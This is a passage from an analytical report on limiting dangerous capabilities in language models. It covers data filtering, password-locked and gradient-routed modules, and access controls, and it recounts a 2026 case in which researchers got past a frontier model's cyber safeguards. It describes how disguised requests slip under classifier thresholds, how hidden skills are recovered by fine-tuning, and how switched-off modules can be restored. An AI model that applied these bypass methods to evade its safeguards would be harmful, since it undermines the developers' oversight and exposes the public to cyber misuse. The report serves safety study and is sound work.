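A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks even slightly suspicious. This also removes a lot of harmless text, but Rathi and Radford found that with enough computing power, larger models could learn the harmless subjects from what was left. Their more aggressive filters still made the models somewhat worse at everything.

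Modern datasets are so large that even small error rates matter. Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens of text, of which one in 10,000 is dangerous, and its filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones. About 15 million dangerous tokens would remain in the training data, roughly a tenth of the unique text that O'Brien and colleagues used in their fine-tuning attack. The remaining text would be scattered and probably less useful than a curated set, but Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that slip through.

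The errors are also unlikely to be random. A blocklist in English will miss the same information in another language. A classifier that recognises text about a dangerous subject can miss text that teaches the underlying skill without mentioning the subject. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review by a large group of experts, concludes that it is difficult to be sure that every harmful example has been removed from datasets as large as those used to train leading models.

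Developers have published little about what they filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned removing harmful text from their training data, but none said precisely how much they removed or how they checked the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for personal data and sexually explicit or similar content, and leaves filtering for individual harms to future work.

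### Relearning, retrieval and inference

Even after perfect filtering, someone with the weights could teach the model what was left out, because a general-purpose model can learn nearly any subject from enough good examples. Google DeepMind's 2024 standard also covered foreseeable fine-tuning, so it is almost impossible to meet if read strictly.

It is more useful to compare the stolen model with one that anyone can download. If an attacker has to supply all of the dangerous knowledge, he could fine-tune an openly available model instead, and the theft would give him little extra. This is an advantage of filtering over unlearning, which leaves most of the knowledge in the weights. But stealing a filtered model could still help an attacker, because a leading model may reason better than any public one and could do more with the same dangerous documents.

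An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model if the model can look things up. In the open-book test, the filtered models used information from a prompt without having learned it, and a model with a search tool can fetch such information itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine, so the model would add little. This is convincing when a single page contains the answer, but less so when the task requires finding dozens of papers, resolving their contradictions and adapting the methods to the equipment at hand, because a novice lacks expert help with that work.

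A model may also work out what its developer removed. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Their small models did not work out how to multiply from what they knew of addition. But a more capable model could calculate 7 × 8 by adding eight sevens, even if it had never seen a multiplication sign. Similarly, a model that knows general chemistry and can reason for a long time might reconstruct a missing step in a dangerous procedure.

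Rathi and Radford point out that classifiers have many more chances to detect a forbidden problem when the model has to work through it at length instead of recalling the answer. This helps only while the model runs on the developer's own servers.

### Why cyber capability is hard to remove

Filtering seems to work best when a capability depends on precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering worked for biology when earlier attempts to filter out toxic language had mixed results. A model can be rude without special knowledge, but it cannot state an obscure finding about a virus unless it has learned it or worked it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also observes that filtering seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

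Offensive cyber skill does not fit this pattern well. Some of it is specialised knowledge that a developer could filter out, such as how a particular piece of malware works, but much of it is ordinary programming ability. To find a security flaw, an engineer reads code, works out what it does with unexpected input, writes a test and runs it. Defenders who want to repair the flaw and programmers looking for ordinary bugs do the same, and an attacker's work differs mainly in what the attacker does after finding the flaw.

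Suppose a developer deleted every article about hacking from the training data but kept the ordinary code. The model could still learn that a program crashes when it writes past the end of a block of memory, because programmers often discuss such bugs. A user could then ask it to find those bugs in someone else's software. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove so much code that the model would no longer be good at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Bengio and colleagues use coding and offensive cyber operations as their example of this conflict between safety and usefulness.

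Unlearning has the same problem. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), hazardous and harmless tasks in dual-use fields share vocabulary and reasoning, so unconstrained unlearning also damages legitimate scientific ability. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, for example classifies a request to bypass a firewall under the general concept of computer networks. A model that had forgotten computer networks could not help with that request, but it would also be useless to a network administrator. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even refusals cannot follow simple topic boundaries in cybersecurity. Refusals can at least depend on the particular request, while unlearning removes the skill for all users.

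It would also be hard to check whether a cyber skill was gone. Deeb and Roger's test requires facts that cannot be inferred from one another, and they acknowledge that programming cannot be split into independent pieces like this. If retraining a model on some programming tasks made it better at others, it could be recovering a hidden skill or learning a new one. Lee and colleagues slowed the relearning of WMDP's cybersecurity material, but the benchmark's multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model can break into a computer.

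### From small models to frontier models

The best evidence that a capability can be removed comes from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests mostly measured factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions or use tools, and they stopped training once the unfiltered version answered half of the original biology questions correctly. Helping someone carry out a biological attack would take planning, troubleshooting and practical judgement, which these models could hardly have provided even without filtering.

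Rathi and Radford found that filtering suppressed medical ability more as models grew, but also that larger models needed less fine-tuning to regain it, relative to the computing power spent on training them. They think the first trend might reverse at larger scales if models become able to learn a subject from a few examples that the filter missed or from a few search results. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

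To find out how much filtering had removed from a frontier model, a developer would ideally train an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data and compare the two, which would roughly double the cost of training. The unfiltered model would also have the capability that the developer wanted to avoid creating. The same problem arises if, as Rathi and Radford suggest, a developer gives the public a filtered model and keeps an unfiltered one for approved users.

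## Experiments on giving each user a different part of one model

Keeping one model for the public and another for approved users is already expensive, and the number of models grows if users need different capabilities. A vaccine laboratory may need virology but not cybersecurity, and a security company may need the reverse. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call the set of capabilities a user is allowed to use a capability profile. They regard training a separate model for each profile, with the other subjects filtered out of its training data, as the gold standard for access control. Someone without permission for virology would then have little to gain from a jailbreak, because their model never learned virology.

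But each profile needs its own training run, and four sensitive subjects give 16 profiles if the developer allows every combination. Each model also needs its own servers, however few people use it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get many profiles from one model.

### Skills locked behind a password

A developer could train a model to show a skill only to users who supply a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models to test whether evaluators can bring out skills that a model hides. They fine-tuned each model to answer well when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In the programming experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion when the password was missing.

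The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password. A single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on programs and other long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Unlocking one skill could also unlock others, including some locked with a different password. Even without good examples, rewarding the model for its better attempts often worked.

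A password lock therefore resembles a trained refusal with an exception for some users. The skill stays in the weights, so a thief or a customer who can fine-tune the model could recover it with little effort. To withhold the skill more securely, the developer has to know which weights hold it and leave them out.

### Steering what a model learns into chosen weights

Those weights are hard to find after training, so Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, chose them in advance. During training, backpropagation calculates a proposed change to each weight, called a gradient. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the text, where 1 lets a change through and 0 blocks it. If stories about forests can change only certain weights, most of what the model learns about forests should end up there, and deleting those weights should remove it.

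Cloud and colleagues trained a model of 28 million parameters on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They added extra neurons to the model, directed what it learned from those stories into the extra neurons, and deleted these neurons after training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed the model's knowledge of the subject better than every alternative they tested, including filtering out the labelled stories.

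That result is surprising, because no mask steers what the model learns from an unlabelled story. Cloud and colleagues attribute it to an effect they call absorption. Once some neurons specialise in a subject, later learning about that subject tends to collect in the same neurons, even when it comes from unlabelled text. In a larger model, they steered only the word "California" into one internal dimension, and words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension.

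Absorption could help with the main weakness of data filtering, which is that classifiers miss some dangerous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a stricter form of gradient routing on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Articles that an ordinary, fallible classifier labelled as biology could change only a reserved set of weights. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them.

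With the reserved weights deleted, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data that were equally good at other subjects. The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, the same as for a model trained with the strictest filter in the comparison and seven times as many as for a model unlearned with RMU. In separate tests on models of 8 to 64 million parameters, less unlabelled material leaked into the other weights as model size increased.

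### Modules that a developer can switch off

Deleting the reserved weights gives every user the same restricted model. Roland and colleagues, most of whom work at AE Studio or Anthropic, instead keep the weights and switch them on only for some users. They call their method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM.

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a large block of neurons. GRAM keeps that block as a core and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. The output of the combined block is

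h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the core, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. To serve someone who has no permission for virology, the developer sets the virology switch to 0 in every layer.

The label on each batch of training text determines which parts of the model learn from it:

- For virology text, the core and the virology module work together. The module always learns, but the core learns only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
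- For general text, the core always learns. Some of the time (a fifth in the main experiment), a randomly chosen module is on as well, so that the core gets used to working with modules and without them.

Roland and colleagues measure the result with a compute ratio. A score of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. A perfect profile would score at least 1 on everything the user is allowed to access and 0 on everything else.

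The first experiment compared GRAM with other methods on a collection of children's stories, treating four story topics as the sensitive subjects. Two of the alternatives use branched fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a general model and then fine-tunes a version of it for each subject. One fine-tunes a full copy of the model, while the other, LoRA, trains only a small add-on and leaves the general model unchanged. Another alternative, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method that makes the finished model's predictions on the unwanted topics as uncertain as possible.

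| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Withheld topics | Withheld topics after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA add-ons | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came close to the filtered models in every column, while fine-tuning almost completely reversed the unlearning. The test was crude because children's stories use much the same language whatever they are about. A model that has never read a story about aliens can still predict one fairly well, which is why the scores for withheld topics were high.

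The same experiment showed why the core has to learn something from the sensitive text, but also that learning more from it can make the withheld topics easier to recover. When the core never learned from that text, the score fell to 0.90 on general stories and 0.88 on permitted topics. When it always did, those scores rose to 0.97 and 1.04, but fine-tuning then brought the score on withheld topics back to 0.97.

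### Tests on virology and cybersecurity

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Another 1% of text covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They tested five profiles: the core alone, and the core with each of the four modules.

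GRAM again performed about as well as five separate filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as those models did, and much better than MaxEnt did. LoRA add-ons are simpler and matched GRAM on all these measures, so they may be enough for a developer who needs only one subject per user and has good labels.

When the researchers switched on several subjects at once, the LoRA add-ons generally interfered with one another. GRAM's modules worked together without loss, although the model had never trained with all of them on, so a single GRAM model could serve all 16 combinations of the four subjects.

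GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. In a test with models of 400 million parameters, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, so the core learned the sensitive subjects from it, and both methods scored 0.85 on subjects that the model was supposed to lack. GRAM ran the unlabelled text through the core and every module together and scored 0.60 on the same subjects. Its general ability was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering. The researchers suspect that absorption explains GRAM's result but have not tested this, and they had to make the modules much smaller to get it.

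They then trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping only virology switched on. Larger models fell further behind on the withheld subjects, while their general ability and virology stayed close to normal. GRAM's results stayed close to those of the filtered models at every size. The researchers think a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning general language, while a larger model also learns the subject itself, which it can't pick up from other text.

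This is the most encouraging evidence for the approach, but the largest models were tested least thoroughly. The researchers ran each experiment only once on models with 2 billion or more parameters. At 5 billion parameters, they also changed how GRAM combined its updates, which made its virology score unexpectedly high. They marked their guess at the normal value with a dotted line.

The fine-tuning attack used about 0.5 million tokens per subject at every model size. That was roughly a fifth of the smallest model's training text on the subject but only 0.2% of the largest model's, so some of the apparent gain in robustness comes from a relatively weak attack. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues say that a better-equipped attacker should expect partial recovery even from a filtered model.

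The labels also make the task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers assigned them by source. "Virology" meant papers from a biomedical archive, so the core presumably still learned whatever the web text explained about viruses. "Cybersecurity" meant papers on security, networks and operating systems. The core still learned ordinary programming, so a low score on those papers would not show that the model could no longer find flaws in software.

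Switching a module off protects against prompts, but someone who steals the complete model can switch it back on. Roland and colleagues found that gradually raising a module's weight from 0 to 1 fully restored the capability. A developer could reduce this risk by serving the public from a copy without the modules, which might also be suitable for open release. The developer would still have to keep the complete model for approved users.

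### Turning down a finished model

GRAM has to be part of a model's original training, but *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing model. It borrows the principle of least privilege from computer security, under which each request should get only the access it needs.

Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying by large tables of numbers, or matrices. Rauba and colleagues replace selected matrices with a sum of simpler pieces:

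W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_g A_g

Here each B is a column of numbers, each A is a row, and g is the privilege level. At the highest level, the sum approximates the original matrix. Level 40 uses the first 40 terms of the sum and level 50 adds the next ten, so lowering the level only removes computations. The researchers fine-tune the model at the highest level and at randomly chosen lower ones, because a model trained only at the highest level would work badly with terms missing.

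In the proposed system, a monitor collects information about each request, an allocator uses this information to choose a privilege level, and an enforcer applies that level inside the model. As its privilege level fell, Pythia-1B, a small research model, failed the hardest bracket-matching puzzles first. In the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers found parts of the network they could turn down to lower its scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, with little loss in other subjects.

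A question's difficulty is a poor guide to its danger, though. One of the allocators Rauba and colleagues tested raises the privilege level whenever the model seems uncertain. This saves computation on easy questions, but it would give more capability to someone asking a hard question about a pathogen, unless another signal stopped it. They do not present their method as a safety guarantee, and they warn that clever prompting or fine-tuning may recover the capabilities it suppresses.

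### When restrictions combine

In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) use the same kind of dial to give each user a fixed profile. Their version of Qwen3-1.7B has 84 dials with ten levels each. For each restriction, they search for a combination of levels that lowers accuracy on one subject in the WMDP benchmark without affecting other subjects.

Before measuring anything, they divided the test questions in two, using one half for the search and the other for the final result. The chemistry restriction lowered chemistry accuracy by 16.0 percentage points on the questions used in the search but by only 5.3 on the new ones. For biology, the reduction shrank from 7.5 points to 3.8. The cybersecurity restriction did not lower cybersecurity accuracy on the new questions, where it rose by one point.

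A user with the biology restriction would still answer about 61% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 65% for a user with full access and 25% for someone guessing. This restriction is too weak to withhold a dangerous capability. The paper is more useful on the problem of combining restrictions, which any system with many user profiles will face.

When a user is denied both biology and chemistry, the system sets each dial to the lower of the two levels those restrictions specify. Vanagas and colleagues prove that the user is then at least as restricted in biology as someone with the biology restriction alone, provided that turning a dial down never makes the model more accurate. That assumption is false, since accuracy rose by up to 4.3 points in 383 of 2,016 measurements when they turned dials down one at a time.

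The proof needs the assumption only when comparing a combined setting with the settings that went into it, and in those comparisons the assumption nearly held. On the new questions, no combination weakened the original restriction by more than 2.4 points, and none of the weakening was statistically significant. On average, the second restriction made the first slightly stronger. So restrictions roughly add up in these experiments, but a developer would have to measure this again for each new model.

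Usefulness does not add up in the same way, because restrictions that each appear harmless in testing can ruin a model when combined. For example, a model might score the right answer to a history question 10 points above the next-best answer, and two restrictions might each reduce that margin by 6. Either restriction alone leaves a margin of 4, so the model still answers correctly, but both together leave a margin of −2, so it answers wrongly. Vanagas and colleagues prove that testing restrictions separately gives no useful upper limit on their combined damage. In a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, no single restriction lowered performance in subjects such as philosophy and history by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1.

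Users with different profiles can also pool the answers they get, so a developer has to test what groups of users could do, even if each profile passes on its own.

All these results assume that users can only send questions and that the system knows who they are. They also describe average accuracy on a chosen set of questions, whereas an attacker looks for a prompt on which the restriction fails. The 2024 standard of no access at all would require a worst-case guarantee, which Vanagas and colleagues leave as an open problem.

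### Deciding who gets which part

None of these mechanisms determines who should have a capability. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a vaccine researcher and an attacker might both ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The wording of the question doesn't show which of them is asking, and an attacker can lie about the reason. Wybitul therefore proposes that the developer sort sensitive knowledge into categories and require a real-world check for each. An identity check might be enough for common gene-editing protocols, while the question about surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate.

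The system also has to recognise when an answer falls into a category. Wybitul considers separate models robust but impractical, since a company might need dozens. Ordinary classifiers could already do this, but expert attacks have exposed their weaknesses. In a third design, the model would contain expert modules, each activating whenever the model needed its knowledge. A separate program would detect the activation and check the user's credentials before letting the answer continue. An attacker who kept the module from activating would also lose access to its knowledge. Wybitul calls this design entirely theoretical. GRAM is simpler in this respect, because the developer can set the switches based on the user's account before the user asks anything.

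The burden on ordinary users could be small. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of requests, and that commercial identity checks cost less than $2 per user. But some legitimate researchers live in countries that don't issue the relevant certificates, and linking users' names to their questions creates a risk of surveillance.

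The strongest objection is that a gate inside the model depends on correctly identifying the user. Someone who logs in with an approved researcher's credentials gets the module, however well the gate is engineered. If each approved account has a one in 1,000 chance of being taken over by an unauthorized person in a given year, the chance that this happens to at least one account is about 5% with 50 accounts. With 10,000 accounts, it is almost certain.

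*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described proposals to require authorisation for dual-use capabilities as "currently hypothetical". For cybersecurity, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends filters that block most users from tasks such as writing exploits, with exceptions for verified defenders, and extra logging that could help detect stolen credentials. A gate inside the model could replace those filters for unverified users, but the developer would still need the logs to monitor verified users.

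### What a frontier developer would have to show

The largest GRAM model has 5 billion parameters and has only learned to predict text. Commercial models also go through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether these would strengthen or weaken the separation. For example, if a developer trained the core on answers that the model had produced with its modules on, the core might learn what was supposed to stay in the modules. A convincing test would therefore use a model that has completed all its training.

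It would also have to measure what people can do with the model. With the relevant module off, testers should not be able to get useful help with troubleshooting a dangerous experiment or breaking into a realistic network, even when they supply documents or give the model a search tool. For cybersecurity, the developer would also have to show that the core still programs well. If programming and hacking abilities are too closely linked to separate, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge they may be, neither GRAM nor separate filtered models will solve the problem.

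Attackers in such a test should get the core's weights and much more than half a million tokens of training text. At least for the most dangerous subject, the developer would also need a separate model of similar size, trained on filtered data, for comparison. Without it, the developer could not tell how much of the recovered ability came from leakage and how much from new learning. Training this model would mean paying for one of the extra runs that GRAM is designed to avoid.

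Finally, the switches have to work in a service with millions of users. A programming error that turned on the wrong module would expose the capability even if training had separated it perfectly. Roland and colleagues expect that deploying GRAM would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. Outside testers would have to try to reach a withheld module from an ordinary account, on the same software the public uses.

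## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards might therefore reach abilities that Anthropic had reserved for the partners. Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to both products, apparently because it had learned of a bypass.

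### From release to return

In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own teams, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

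Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon prompted the model in a way that got past its safeguards, and it identified a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government became aware of the researchers' report.

Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

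Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models and advised companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Such checks would do little about a jailbreak, because US citizens could have kept using Fable 5 and the bypass would have worked just as well for them. The order closed the prompting route only because Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone, including the hundreds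 of millions of people it said had access.

### The dispute over how serious the bypass was

The directive cited national security authorities but, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be the jailbreak, and said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. This account of the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, whose product the government had restricted and which had an obvious interest in presenting the jailbreak as minor.

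Officials still had reason to worry. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* repeats a claim that the US National Security Agency used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours. Officials who heard that somebody had bypassed the safeguards on the same underlying model could not immediately know how much else the technique would unlock. If they waited to find out, attackers might use the technique in the meantime.

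Anthropic replied that the technique had not unlocked any special capability. It gave the same tasks to weaker models, and some of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Techzine also judged the bypass "minor" at most, though it admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

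This comparison is good evidence that the Amazon researchers' results added little to what attackers already had. It is weaker evidence about what the technique can do. The vulnerabilities in the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed were, in its words, "previously known" and "minor", so they could not show whether the same prompt would also have worked on a flaw that only Mythos 5 can find. Finding out would require trying the technique on much harder targets. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it does not describe such a test.

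Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants it done through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. The letter contained no details and took effect immediately, so it did not meet that standard. The objection is reasonable, although a slower process would need a way to act while the facts are still uncertain.

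The episode may also have affected other developers. Techzine reported on 1 July that OpenAI was holding back the public release of GPT-5.6 in favour of a staggered one, and guessed that the treatment of Fable 5 was the reason.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's argument that the bypass was minor depends on how it had set its classifiers. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

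Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 according to how dangerous it looks, and that 100 requests in a million are harmful. If it blocks everything above 80, it might stop 90 of the harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. If it blocks everything above 40, it might stop 99 of the harmful requests and 20,000 harmless ones. The lower threshold lets through one harmful request instead of ten, but it also blocks 19,000 more harmless ones.

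The margin also limits what weak jailbreaks can achieve. Suppose a disguise lowers the score of any request by 30 points. A request for ransomware that scored 95 now scores 65, which would get past a threshold of 80 but not a threshold of 40. A request to look for common bugs that scored 60 now scores 30 and gets past both. The attacker has bypassed the safeguard, but only for a request that the classifier was blocking out of caution. Anthropic believes that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was of this kind.

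A disguise that lowered scores by 60 points would let the ransomware through as well, so any fixed margin protects only against disguises up to a certain strength. Real disguises also don't lower every score equally. Anthropic distinguishes narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, from universal ones.

After the model's return, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what the classifiers should block. It sorts requests related to cybersecurity into four categories:

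- Prohibited use covers ransomware, malware development and the sabotage of power or water systems, among other things. These help attackers far more than defenders, and the classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual use covers work that professionals do with permission and criminals do without it, such as developing exploits or breaking into a network to test it. Anthropic expects to block this until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors.
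- Low-risk dual use covers activities such as scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic means to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as part of the margin.
- Benign use covers debugging, secure coding, installing security updates and similar work. When the classifiers block it, they have made a mistake.

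Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, adds that a request can be permitted, refused or monitored.

Searching for vulnerabilities falls into two of these categories, depending on how hard the vulnerability is to find. Anthropic wants to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss and allow the discovery of the rest, because defenders need to find flaws to fix them. But someone who asks a model to check a program usually doesn't know what is wrong with it, so a classifier usually can't tell from the request which kind of flaw the model will find. A classifier that reads the answer can identify the flaw, but it would also have to judge whether a competitor's model could have found it. A large margin avoids some of these judgements by blocking both kinds of discovery.

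The categories also make part of the Amazon report harder to dismiss. The vulnerabilities fit the low-risk category if Anthropic is right that other models could find them. But exploit development is in the high-risk category, and Anthropic writes separately that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, with no exception for those that weaker models could write. Defenders often write a short demonstration to confirm that a flaw is real, and Anthropic described the behaviour in the report as routine defensive work. Even so, Fable 5 had apparently produced at least one thing that its safeguards were supposed to stop, and not only something in the margin.

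### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this one known technique, which Anthropic specifically trained the classifier to stop. The classifier might still miss most attempts that use a new technique.

An attacker could still repeat the reported technique until one attempt got through. Anthropic says that in the few cases where it still gets through, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. If so, the technique is now nearly useless, even when repeated.

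The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This could be true of the old safeguards even though the Amazon researchers had got past them, because a safeguard can be strong compared with others and still have a bypass.

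The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use, so the added false alarms partly affect the customers it least wants to block. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The user may still get an answer, which makes a false alarm less annoying than a flat refusal.

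Opus 4.8, which replaces Fable 5 when the new classifier stops a user, is one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. The user may therefore still get much the same help, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. This arrangement makes sense if the aim is to restrict access only to capabilities that Fable 5 has and weaker models lack, but not if the aim is to keep everyone from automated vulnerability searches.

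### Anthropic's view of perfect resistance

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it suspects "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". It added that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones. At the end of June it repeated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. FAR.AI did not find one either in its July tests, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* summarises. There was also a claim in July of a bypass for all leading models, but the bypass was unpublished and the claim remains unconfirmed.

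Anthropic had a motive to say that jailbreaks are unavoidable, because its model had just been withdrawn over one. But it says it made the same point when it released the model, and AISI's testing supports the claim. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

Anthropic therefore tries to make any jailbreak either narrow or very hard to find, rather than to prevent jailbreaks entirely. It also monitors use so that it can shut down successful attacks quickly. To make this possible, it requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, a policy that it says has real drawbacks with customers. It argues that the resulting risk is comparable to that of models already in use across the industry. This is a bounded-risk argument, like those developers make in misuse safety cases.

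Anthropic also argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new deployments by all frontier developers. This is probably true, given how many systems testers have broken, but the stricter standard could still be right. If a capability is dangerous enough, halting deployment may be the correct result. Google DeepMind accepted a similar consequence in principle in its 2024 framework, when it promised not to release a model with a critical capability until suitable mitigations were ready. The disagreement is about whether Fable 5 was dangerous enough to justify this, which depends on what capabilities the bypass could give access to.

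### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In June 2026 there was no agreed way to answer that question. Anthropic saw this as a large part of the problem, because developers had no common basis for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first and governments had none for deciding when to intervene. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The early version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), scores a jailbreak on four axes.

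| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or kinds of attack |
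| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

The evaluator adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

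Evaluators may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may need to raise it because adding scores can understate a jailbreak that is extreme in one respect. For example, a technique that revealed a single unknown flaw in software used worldwide might work only once and take great skill, so it would score low on breadth and ease. Anthropic gives such a discovery as a reason to raise the level. Other reasons are that the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, or that an attacker could combine it with other unfixed ones.

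Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it that month, before any other tool could, would have received a severe rating. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner already detects the vulnerability.

By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do everything that the jailbreak in the Amazon report unlocked, so it would presumably also be rated CJS-0. Anthropic, whose model the government restricted, has therefore proposed a scale that gives little weight to the reason for the restriction. The logic is defensible, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. But the whole rating depends on one comparison with existing tools, and evaluators can make a jailbreak look less serious by testing it only on easy tasks.

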